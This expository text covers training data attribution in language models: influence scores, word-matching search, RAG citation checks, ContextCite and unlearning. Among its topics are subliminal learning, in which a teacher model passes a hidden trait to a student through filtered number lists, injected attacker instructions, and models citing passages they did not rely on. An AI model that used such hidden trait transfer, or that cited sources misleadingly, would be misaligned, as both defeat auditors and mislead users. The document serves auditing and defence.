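Deletion worked better with MAGIC. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly about biology, and deleted the 10% of tokens with the most influence on a test of hazardous biological knowledge. The retrained model's loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after a random deletion. To save computation, they trained only adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, so the result covers what the adapters learned and not the original pre-training.

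### The largest models and corpora so far

By late 2026, attribution software could handle very large models, but not together with the corpora they were trained on. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several methods on a 110-billion-parameter Qwen model using four Nvidia H200 processors. Quirke and colleagues' library can run simple gradient products on a 72-billion-parameter model with eight older A100 processors, but can run EK-FAC only on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

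The Qwen run was a speed test on 512 short passages. TrackStar covered far more text, but with a smaller model. These are the most extensive runs:

| Work | Model size (parameters) | Training text scored | Check on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM | 110 billion | 262,144 tokens | None at this size |
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion | A small part of the corpus | Comparison with a slower calculation |
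| TrackStar | 8 billion | 160 billion tokens | Tail-patch |
| MAGIC, run with Bergson | 7 billion | 130 million tokens | Deletion and retraining |
| STRIDE | 1.38 billion | 18.2 billion tokens | LDS |

With EK-FAC, the 110-billion-parameter model processed 5.6 passages per second, each 512 tokens long. At that rate, the four processors would need about 21 months to score TrackStar's 160 billion tokens, and about 51 years for the 4.6 trillion that OLMoTrace searches. More processors would cut the time roughly in proportion, since each can score a different part of the corpus. A developer could probably afford this for a few important cases. But Liu, Zhou and colleagues compared scores with retraining only on models of up to 7 billion parameters and 65,536 tokens, so nobody knows how accurate the scores would be for a larger model.

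### Why the scores do not add up to the prediction

In a model built on raw counts, the contributions of all the documents add up to the prediction. Influence scores don't, even when they are accurate. For "sat" after "the cat", the figures are:

| Document | Contribution | Exact removal effect | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.333 | −0.167 | −0.111 |
| D2 | 0 | +0.333 | +0.222 |
| D3 | 0.333 | −0.167 | −0.111 |
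| D4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |

At a minimum of the loss, the influence estimates add up to zero, because each is the same linear function of a document's gradient and the gradients there sum to zero. So an auditor can't convert a score into a percentage of the output, as they can with a contribution or the traceable share of a kNN-LM's prediction.

The sum of the scores for part of the corpus can also be a bad estimate of the effect of deleting that part. In the larger example, "sat" follows "the cat" in 200 cases out of 300. The estimate for deleting any one of the 200 is almost perfect, at −0.0011, and the 200 estimates add up to −0.22. But deleting all 200 lowers the probability by 0.67, to zero. The sum is too small because each score measures only the small effect of deleting one copy while the others remain.

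The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit so that the shares add up. It averages the effect of adding a document over every order in which the documents could be added. Quirke and colleagues note that calculating it exactly requires training a model on every subset of the corpus. Four documents would require 16 models, and for TrackStar's 365 million documents the number of models would have about 110 million digits.

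A corpus can contain thousands of near-duplicates of the same passage, as Shilov and colleagues found. If a model learned an answer from thousands of them, removing any one would change almost nothing, so an accurate method would give each a score close to zero. An auditor who checks only the highest-scoring documents could miss the source of the answer. The auditor has to group the near-duplicates before estimating the effect of removing them together.

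## Why texts that state a fact and texts that influence the answer differ

Influence scores take a great deal of computation and are often inaccurate, so most audits of training text will start with a search for the documents most like an output. This assumes that those documents produced the output, which is nearly true by construction in a model built on raw counts but may be false in a neural model. Auditors can test the assumption with facts whose origin is known.

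### Facts with a known source

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) collected facts with a known origin. They found facts in Wikipedia that Google's mT5 model got wrong, fine-tuned the model on sentences stating those facts, and kept the facts it then got right. The fine-tuning sentences were the obvious sources of these facts.

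They then tested how well several methods could pick these sentences out of a few hundred candidates. BM25, the formula OLMoTrace uses for ranking, scores texts by shared words. TracIn compares gradients, and a third method compares the model's internal representations of texts. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, where 1 is perfect, for BM25 and for the best version of each of the other two methods.

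| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Internal representations | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| TracIn | 0.62 | 1.00 |

BM25 did best on the real facts, although it uses nothing from the model and would return the same list for any other. The real facts suited it because a question about a person and the sentence that answers it usually share the person's name. They also put the gradient methods at a disadvantage, because if a model has partly learned a fact in pre-training, its loss on the fact is low and its gradients are small, which leaves a gradient method little to detect. Akyürek and colleagues call this saturation.

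The invented facts removed both problems. They linked made-up entities that could not have appeared in the model's earlier training data, and each entity had several names, so "entity-4" in a question could be "IV-entity" in the source. On these facts the order reversed, and TracIn did better than BM25. BM25 still often put a true source first, but only 52% of its top ten sentences were true sources, compared with 99.5% for TracIn. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports a similar weakness on ordinary text, where BM25's results became much worse after paraphrasing and shared wording sometimes led it to retrieve sentences that contradicted the claim.

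The test counts a sentence as a source only if it states the fact. But a model might have inferred that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying that he was born in Honolulu, and the test would penalize a method for finding that sentence. One result also suggests that TracIn was partly measuring resemblance. On the real facts, it did better with gradients from before the fine-tuning (0.62) than with gradients from the fine-tuning (0.49), even though the model learned the facts during fine-tuning.

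### Word matching against influence in a whole corpus

Chang and colleagues separated the two questions that this test combines. They used an 8-billion-parameter model and 5,415 facts, each written as a prompt such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". For each fact, BM25 and their gradient method, TrackStar, each chose ten texts. They checked whether each text stated the fact, and used the tail-patch test to measure how much one more training step on that text raised the probability of the right answer. They did this first with 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and then with the model's entire training corpus of 160 billion tokens.

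| Texts chosen by | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a stating text in the top ten | Average tail-patch change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, from Wikipedia sentences | 0.592 | 77% | +0.41 |
| TrackStar, from Wikipedia sentences | 0.365 | 50% | +0.90 |
| BM25, from the training corpus | 0.687 | 85% | +0.83 |
| TrackStar, from the training corpus | 0.338 | 52% | +2.11 |

BM25 was much better at finding texts that state the fact, and TrackStar was more than twice as good at finding texts that raise the probability of the answer. Matching words is enough to find texts that state the fact, because a sentence giving Carleton College's location will almost always contain "Carleton College" and the name of a country.

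TrackStar's high score on the tail-patch test was not guaranteed, even though TrackStar ranks texts by their gradients and the test takes a step along a gradient. When Chang and colleagues ranked the corpus by a simpler product of gradients, which predicts the effect of one step more directly, the average change was only 0.04 points. The difference comes from TrackStar's corrections, especially scaling gradients to the same length.

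Even a perfect choice of stating texts would not have matched TrackStar. Sentences that the Wikipedia dataset labels as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar. The test shows that many texts with a strong effect on an answer do not state it. The stating sentences may still have taught the model the fact. If it learned the fact from them early in training, further training on them would have little effect.

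### What the influential texts contained

For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 training texts, nearly 40% of the texts TrackStar selected stated the fact, and about another 40% matched at least part of one of the names. Across all facts, 62% of the selected texts contained at least part of the answer.

Some of the texts supported the answer indirectly. Asked for the native language of the poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the model answered Dutch, and the top text said that he was born in Amsterdam. Other texts seem to have supported a guess. The model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top text was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about human rights in Ethiopia. The model may simply have associated the first name with the country. For "Disneyland is named after", the top text was about a town named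 after a settler called Robert Gerlaw. That text is unrelated to Disney but has the same form as the answer.

There were also plain errors. The top text for the question about the city where Cadillac was founded was an advertisement for a comedy podcast. Another text repeated "this entry is only available in English" many times, and its small similarities to the question probably added up to a high score.

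TrackStar selected more texts that state the fact as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and as they trained on more text. Chang and colleagues suggest that more capable models depend more on plain statements and less on associations between names. If so, the assumption behind search-based auditing should hold better for larger models. But the trend covers only three models, all small by current standards, and the gap was still large for the largest model.

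### Deleting the texts that state a fact

Retraining is stronger evidence than either score. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained a small GPT-2-type model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it with multiple-choice questions about facts that link two names. They counted a fact as known only if the right answer ranked first under three different wordings. The model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts that had reasonable support in the corpus. The researchers then deleted every sentence that contained both names of a known fact, as well as sentences that contained only one of the names if it was fairly rare, and trained a new model.

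The new model no longer gave the right answer for 261 of the facts, but it still did for roughly 400. Some of those correct answers may be due to chance, or the filter may have missed sentences that used an unusual form of a name. Even so, the result suggests that a model can often give the right answer without training on a sentence that states it.

For facts that did depend on the deleted text, Sindlinger and colleagues used K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, to check whether that text received the highest influence scores. Across the ten highest-scoring sentences for each fact, only 19% contained both names in the fact, while 66% contained just one, such as "Paris" for the fact that Paris is the capital of France. This is partly because the method scales gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October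 23." therefore scored high. TrackStar uses the same scaling, so some of its partial matches may have the same cause.

*Rewriting History* (2025) altered training documents and then retrained models from saved checkpoints. Adding documents that mention both names improved the models' knowledge of the facts in every case. The results also suggest that documents that don't mention both names contribute to this knowledge.

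The same pattern appears in grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues found that sentences such as "the boy hurt his knee" could support a model's preference for "the boy hurt himself" over "the boy hurt herself", though a search for "himself" would miss them.

### Procedures instead of answers

For reasoning questions, searching for the answer is even less likely to find the influential text. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points. They used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pre-training documents by their influence on each answer, and looked for the answer in the top 500.

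| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For the reasoning questions, Ruis and colleagues counted an answer as present even if its steps were spread across several documents. They instead found documents that show how to do the calculation. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included at least one that explained the method in code or mathematics. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas most factual questions had their own sets of influential documents.

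The fall from 55% to 30% doesn't contradict Chang and colleagues' finding about scale. The two percentages aren't comparable because the larger model had harder factual questions, such as the year Yale's Beinecke Library opened.

The main objection is that the models may have copied their reasoning from documents outside the sample, since 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, are a small part of the pre-training text. Ruis and colleagues reply that the sample did contain answers, but they ranked low. This is convincing for arithmetic, where they found answers to individual steps outside the top 500 for 13 of the 20 questions. It is weaker for slopes and linear equations, where they found only three such steps, so there was little to rank. For those tasks, the consistent influence of the same documents across questions is better evidence, particularly since it mostly disappeared for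 control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning.

Ruis and colleagues also left out the fine-tuning data, where OLMoTrace found a line of working from a competition problem, so their result doesn't rule out a model copying such a line. But it does mean that an auditor who finds "7 − 4 = 3" in the corpus has learned very little about how the model did the subtraction.

Search can also fail on factual questions, because many of the influential documents that contained the answer gave it in another language, such as Spanish or Portuguese.

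### Whether different methods agree

The choice between word matching and influence scores would hardly matter if they usually ranked documents in much the same order. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models of up to 8 billion parameters separately on five datasets, producing 35 models, and used every method to score 1,000 training documents per model.

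Methods generally agreed about which documents resemble each other only when they belonged to the same family, and this held across models. Another test used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Only pairs of methods from the same family were consistently right more than 75% of the time. Between families, only word-matching and text-embedding methods exceeded 65%. The full rankings agreed less well, and even within families they were clearly correlated only for the text-embedding methods.

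The prediction test fits a separate rule for each output, and the rule may reverse the order, so two methods that rank documents in exactly opposite orders would pass it perfectly. This probably explains why an influence function and simpler gradient methods could predict each other's choices well even though their rankings had almost no correlation. Such methods aren't interchangeable in an audit, because the documents one lists as most helpful might be the ones the other lists as most harmful.

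Schoenegger and Roth also read some of the disputed cases. BM25 often matched documents because they shared a prompt template. Gradient methods tended to group documents by what the model has to do, putting refusals of unsafe requests together with statements of the model's knowledge cut-off date.

The study measures whether the methods agree, not which one is right. Two methods can agree because they make the same mistake, and a method that disagrees with all the others could be the accurate one. The study also warns that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

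### A trait that the training text never mentions

In the experiments so far, the influential text had some visible connection with the output, even if it was only a shared name or a method of calculation. Subliminal learning removes that connection. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. The researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
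2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter deletes any continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

A search of this training data for "cat", or for any text about animals, would find nothing. Training on the numbers passes on the trait because the teacher and the student start from the same parameters. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher wrote moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the text is about.

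The theorem doesn't guarantee a visible change in behaviour, and the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained adapters of different sizes on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and found that the effect faded if the adapter was too small or too large, and disappeared if they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student named the wolf in 50% of answers under the system prompt it had trained with, but in only 13% without one. Cloud and colleagues did find the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them.

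Influence scores don't depend on what a text is about, so they might identify influential texts that search can't find. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using three models and three animals for each. They scored the number lists for their influence on naming the animal, then trained new students on only the highest- or lowest-scoring part. The best result was for Qwen2.5-3B and dogs, where the top 10% of tokens under EK-FAC produced the full effect. With elephants, the same model and method separated the data much less clearly.

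Scores for single tokens worked better than scores for whole lists. In three of the nine combinations of model and animal, EK-FAC's ranking of whole lists had no detectable effect on how often students named the animal. The signal is probably in a few tokens spread over many lists, and averaging hides it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tries to avoid this problem in ordinary text by adding up only the scores of a document's highest-scoring tokens.

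Attribution can therefore sometimes find a cause that no search for content could, but not dependably, and the auditor must know which trait to ask about. Egan and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require knowing the trait. They have the same teacher generate datasets for several different tasks, fine-tune a copy of the base model on each, and compare the changes in the parameters. Changes needed for a task vary between datasets, while the change that carries the trait is nearly constant, so the method divides the average of each change by its variance. Suppose that a task-related change measures 2, 6 and 10 in three copies, and the trait's change measures 0.9, 1 and 1.1. The averages are 6 and 1, but dividing by the variances gives about 0.56 and 150, which makes the trait's change stand out.

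Exaggerating this change makes the model mention the hidden preference in unrelated conversations, where a person can notice it. In tests with animal preferences, the method recovered the trait without any hint of what it was. But it identifies the trait, not the text that carried it, and it always produces a result, even if there is no trait to find. It also assumes that the auditor can get several datasets from the same teacher. A record of which model generated each part of the training data would be more useful for finding these datasets than any search of the text.

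### What to report when search and influence disagree

Suppose a search finds a document that states the answer but has a low influence score. The model may have learned the fact from this document early in training, thousands of near-duplicates may share the effect, the estimate may be wrong, or the answer may have come from elsewhere. The auditor should report where and how often the statement appears in the corpus, and that its effect on the model is unknown. The document is useful as corroborative evidence even if it had no effect.

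In the opposite case, a document has a high score but doesn't state the answer. An auditor shouldn't cite it as support for the answer, or discard it as noise just because it looks irrelevant. The auditor should report the method, the model version, how much of the training text they scored, and the results of any test of the method's accuracy on a comparable model. Anything the highest-scoring documents seem to have in common is only a hypothesis about why they mattered. Matlin and colleagues point out that shared words, a document's structure and its source can all produce the same score.

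If the answer matters enough, the auditor can ask the developer to remove each group of documents in turn, with their near-duplicates, retrain several times, and compare the results with those from random deletions of the same size. This is realistic for fine-tuning data but rarely for pre-training data. The tail-patch test is a weaker substitute that takes less compute, and it should cover both groups.

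The auditor should also choose the methods before seeing any results and publish what each one found, because when 12 methods disagree, at least one will probably support almost any conclusion. If neither search nor influence finds a plausible source, the report should list the cause as unknown. The student model learned its preference for cats entirely from its training text, yet a search of that text would have found only numbers.

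## Whether cited sources support an answer and whether the model used them

Tracing an answer to training documents is slow and uncertain, so many AI assistants look up other documents when a question arrives and cite those. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and it usually works in four steps:

1. A program searches a collection, such as the web or a company's files, for text related to the question.
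2. It puts the best passages into the prompt, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them.
3. The language model writes an answer.
4. The model marks each statement with the number of a passage.

These citations refer to text that the model received with the question and that may never have been in its training corpus. A kNN-LM uses a fixed formula to factor stored text into each probability. In RAG, the network processes the passages like any other prompt text and may use, misinterpret or ignore them. Even when a passage supports the answer, the answer may have come from the network's parameters.

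Some systems write the answer first and then look for pages to cite, much as OLMoTrace searches for matching text afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that citations added this way can't reflect how the model reached its answer. Citations written along with the answer might reflect it, but they aren't guaranteed to.

### Two tests for a citation

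The test for support is whether the cited passage entails the statement. Under the usual standard, "attributable to identified sources", a statement passes if a reader would accept it with the words "According to the cited page" in front. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used this standard to define two scores:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements about the world

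citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each half. The second cites an irrelevant page, and the third cites nothing. Recall is 1/3 because only the first sentence is fully supported by its citations. Precision is 2/3 because two of the three citations count: pages that each support half a statement both count if together they support all of it. A system could raise its recall by citing every page on the web for every sentence, but its precision would then be close to zero. Neither score measures whether the answer is true, since a cited page may be wrong.

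To test whether a model relied on a passage, someone can remove or alter the passage and check whether the answer changes. Wallat and colleagues use the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model answers "Berlin" and cites a passage that says so, so the citation passes the support test. If the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.99 with the passage and 0.98 without it, the citation fails the reliance test, because the model hardly needed the passage. If someone changes "Berlin" to "Bonn" in the passage and the model still answers "Berlin", that is further evidence that it answered from memory. For a question about a new museum's opening hours, removing the passage might lower the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.01, and the citation would pass both tests.

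The two tests apply the distinction between corroborative and contributive attribution to the text in the prompt. A citation can pass one test and fail the other. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, notes that a model can invent a citation while its verdict follows the real authority, or cite a real and accurate authority that had no effect on its verdict.

### How often the cited pages support the answer

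In February and March 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that write answers with citations. The questions included old Google searches, new posts from a Reddit forum and essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. A team of 34 people judged the answers:

| System | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Helpfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
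| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5 | 74.5 | 4.50 |

YouChat greatly lowers the average recall, which is 65% for the other three systems. The system with the most precise citations was rated least helpful, and the one with the least precise citations was rated most helpful. Four systems are too few to show a general pattern, but Liu, Zhang and Liang offer a plausible explanation. Bing Chat copied closely from the pages it cited, which made its citations accurate even when the copied text didn't answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

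Human judges are slow, so *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced ALCE, the first automatic benchmark for cited answers. A separate model trained to recognise entailment checks whether the cited passages imply each statement. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) describes ALCE's three sets of questions: ambiguous factual questions, requests for simple explanations, and questions whose answers are lists. According to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), even the best systems in the original tests fully supported only about half of their answers. A survey, *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), found nine studies that reused the benchmark.

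Later systems have scored higher on some tests but not all. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and concluded that all were bad at citing news. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two benchmarks of 100 research tasks each. On the first, from 2025, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On the second, drawn from Perplexity users' requests, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

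*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined the summaries that Google shows above its search results. The researchers split each summary into single claims and compared them with the full text of every cited page. They found 11.0% of the claims inconsistent with the pages. Among these, claims that no cited page mentioned were about 2.6 times as common as claims that a cited page contradicted.

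Some of the 11.0% were not Google's errors. In the climate category the rate was 48%, mainly because Google gave live temperatures and forecasts, and the weather pages changed before the researchers saved them. The researchers also left out pages of user-generated content. If those pages supported every claim that cited them, the overall rate would fall to about 5.3%. An auditor therefore needs a copy of each page as it was when the system wrote the answer.

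*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) studied Google's summaries on medical questions. One summary advised keeping a child awake, though none of the cited pages did. The study identified 24,060 statements but could score only 12,175 of them against a cited page. The others had no citation, or cited at least one page that the researchers couldn't recover. A support rate for the scored half isn't comparable with the 51.5% recall reported in 2023, which counted uncited statements as failures. The automatic checker was also too strict. In 16 of its 19 disagreements with human judges, the judges thought the page supported the statement.

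When a model is asked for word-for-word quotes, a program can check whether each quote appears in the source, though someone still has to judge whether it supports the claim. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), all the quotes that Claude Opus 5 gave for its clinical claims matched the source, ignoring small differences in form, compared with 69% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Research tools that use several agents can introduce errors at more steps. One agent may search and take notes, and another may write the report from those notes without seeing the source pages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) distinguishes errors in which the report goes beyond the notes, relies on uncited notes, or drops citations that the notes contained. An auditor needs both the notes and the report to tell these errors apart.

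### When a citation follows the words

A model may answer from memory and then cite a passage that looks suitable. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, and they looked for it in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter Cohere model trained to give cited answers. The model first answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a phrase for which it had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin", added the phrase to a different passage and ran the model again.

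When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage for it 12% of the time if the passage came from a random document, 57% if it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The last two rates are high, but the 57% applies only to one model and one kind of alteration.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer and cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

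Such a move happened for 145 of 1,123 cited sentences (13%) on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 25 of 864 (3%) on a set of web pages. When Khan and Bhuyan added words to a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence, the new answer cited that passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases. The added words don't explain this high rate, because the rate was 100% in a control test where they added no words.

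Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None was detectably better than the original model, and one was 3 percentage points worse on the web pages. The rewards did not depend on which passage the agent cited.

Once the words are in the plot summary, a model that cites it is arguably following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applies. The test also measures whether a citation moves, not whether the model relied on the cited passage, so a model that answered everything from memory and then picked the right article each time would pass. The 13% is therefore not the share of ordinary citations that point to unused passages, which could be higher or lower.

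### Measuring reliance by removing parts of the prompt

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measure reliance directly. Their method removes parts of the prompt and records how the probability of the answer changes:

1. A program splits the supplied text into sentences.
2. It removes a random selection of sentences and has the model calculate the probability of its original answer. It repeats this with other random selections.
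3. It converts each probability p into a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, but logits have no limits, so it makes more sense to add up effects on them.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the logit from which sentences were present:

logit ≈ constant + sum of the weights of the sentences present

Each sentence's weight is its score. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. The method therefore needs few runs. For a 98-sentence article about Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough to identify the two sentences mainly responsible for the model's answer about the weather.

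The next table shows why the removals are random. Sentences A and B contribute different information in the first case and state the same fact in the second.

| Sentences present | Different information: probability | Logit | Same fact: probability | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| A only | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| B only | 0.27 | −0.99 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
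| Neither | 0.05 | −2.94 | 0.05 | −2.94 |

In the first case, A adds 3.93 to the logit whether or not B is present, and B adds 1.95 whether or not A is present, so the linear model fits exactly. In the second case, removing either sentence alone changes nothing, so an auditor who tried only that would conclude that the model used neither. But random selections sometimes remove both. Averaged over the four rows, the presence of each sentence raises the logit by 2.94, so both get credit (slightly less after LASSO's penalty). The fit is no longer exact, though. With neither sentence present, the linear model predicts a probability of 0.19 instead of 0.05.

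Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three tasks. They used the linear datamodeling score, which is also used to test influence scores for training data. The score takes far less computation for text in the prompt, because each removal requires running the model once instead of retraining it. With only 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat every other method tested, including those based on semantic similarity and the model's own attention weights. The attention method came close on Llama but did badly on Phi.

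Such a score can reveal what a search for supporting passages would miss. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no passage supports the claim, but ContextCite should give the misread sentence a high score. When a model followed an instruction that attackers had hidden in the supplied text, that instruction got the highest score more than 95% of the time. If the model answers from memory, as in the Berlin example, no sentence should get a high score.

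The auditor needs to edit the prompt and read the model's probabilities, so the method suits a developer or anyone running an open model better than the user of a commercial assistant.

### Models that cite their own training documents

A model could in principle name the training documents behind an answer without looking anything up, but ordinary models are unreliable at this. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) classified 24,518 responses and found that 55% gave a reference whose title did not appear in a search of bibliographic databases. The rate was lower for newer models: 83% for GPT-4o mini (July 2024) and 14.5% for GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

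Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters to cite the source of its answers. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each document an identifier, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh", made from the surnames in it. They trained the model first on the documents with their identifiers, then on examples of questions answered with the identifier of the source.

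The test used documents that had not appeared in those examples. When the identifier followed every sentence in the training text, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. With random numbers as identifiers, its first choice was right 39.8% of the time, so it was not just guessing from surnames. Putting the identifier only at the end of each document failed unless the model also learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

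Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved to real text and used document titles as identifiers. Adding titles to the documents was not enough. They therefore generated practice questions in both directions, some asking for facts from a named document and others requiring the model to name the documents behind a fact. This added about seven times as much text as the original corpus. The table gives the citation precision of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, in percent:

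| Source of the documents | No training on the documents | Titles added | Titles and practice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| Web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| Invented documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 |

The practice questions helped a great deal, but about seven in ten citations were still wrong. Wikipedia's titles are easy to guess because they usually name their subject, which explains how the model reached 20% without any training on the documents. Huang and colleagues used a separate test on the invented documents to check whether guessing also explained the other results. Precision was 56% when the right title closely resembled the question and answer, and still 40% when hundreds of other titles resembled them more. The model had therefore learned some real links between facts and documents.

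Even so, a model predicts a citation as it predicts the rest of its text, by calculating which identifier is likely to follow the question and the answer. The identifier comes after the answer, so it can't have caused the answer. Both research teams also restricted the model to identifiers that exist, so a wrong citation looks as credible as a right one.

Training also rewards the model for naming a document that supports the answer. In the invented biographies, each fact appeared in only one document, so the supporting document was also where the model had learned the fact. With real text, the model may have learned the fact from other documents, so a correct citation shows only that the cited document supports the answer.

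### Which properties of counts retrieval restores

RAG restores occurrence and a useful form of the removal effect for the passages in the prompt. If the system saves the passages, anyone can check whether a quote is in them. Removing a passage and running the model again shows its effect on that answer without retraining. Deleting the document from the whole collection may have a different effect, because the search may retrieve another passage instead, which may say the same thing.

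Someone who has the model, its settings and the exact prompt can recompute the output. A user of a commercial assistant usually lacks all three, and repeating the question may retrieve different pages. An auditor can count the passages that support a statement, but this only partly recovers the strength of the evidence, because several passages may copy the same page and the model's confidence need not depend on how many there are. None of this recovers each source's contribution in the way n-gram counts do. Those counts divide the probability itself into exact shares, whereas ContextCite's weights estimate how each sentence affects the logit.

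These methods don't trace information that comes from the model's parameters. The passage about Berlin barely affected the answer, so an auditor who wants to know where the model learned the answer still has to search and score the training text.

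## Removing a source's effect from a model

People who find their writing or personal data in a training corpus may want the model to stop using it. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have personal data erased, though lawyers still debate how it applies to a trained model.

Count-based models set the standard for removal. Subtracting a document's n-gram counts and updating everything that depends on them gives exactly the same model as building it without the document, regardless of the order in which the documents were counted.

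For a neural model, exact removal gives the same result as retraining without the data, apart from the randomness of training. Approximate removal starts from the trained parameters and adjusts them until the model behaves roughly like a retrained one. Researchers call both "machine unlearning", and most methods for language models are approximate.

### Exact removal by replaying the training run

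"The model trained without the document" can mean several models. If the remaining examples move up to fill the gap, the batches change and training ends with different parameters. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) therefore keeps every other example in its original place and fills the gap with a dummy that has zero weight. The training program has to record the order of the examples, the random seeds and the step sizes, and save copies of the parameters during training. To delete an example, the developer loads the last copy saved before the model first used it and replays the rest of the run.

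With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the replay produced the same parameters, bit for bit, as a separate run without the deleted examples. But the runs were short, used one processor, and covered only further training, so the method could not remove anything the model had learned in its original pre-training.

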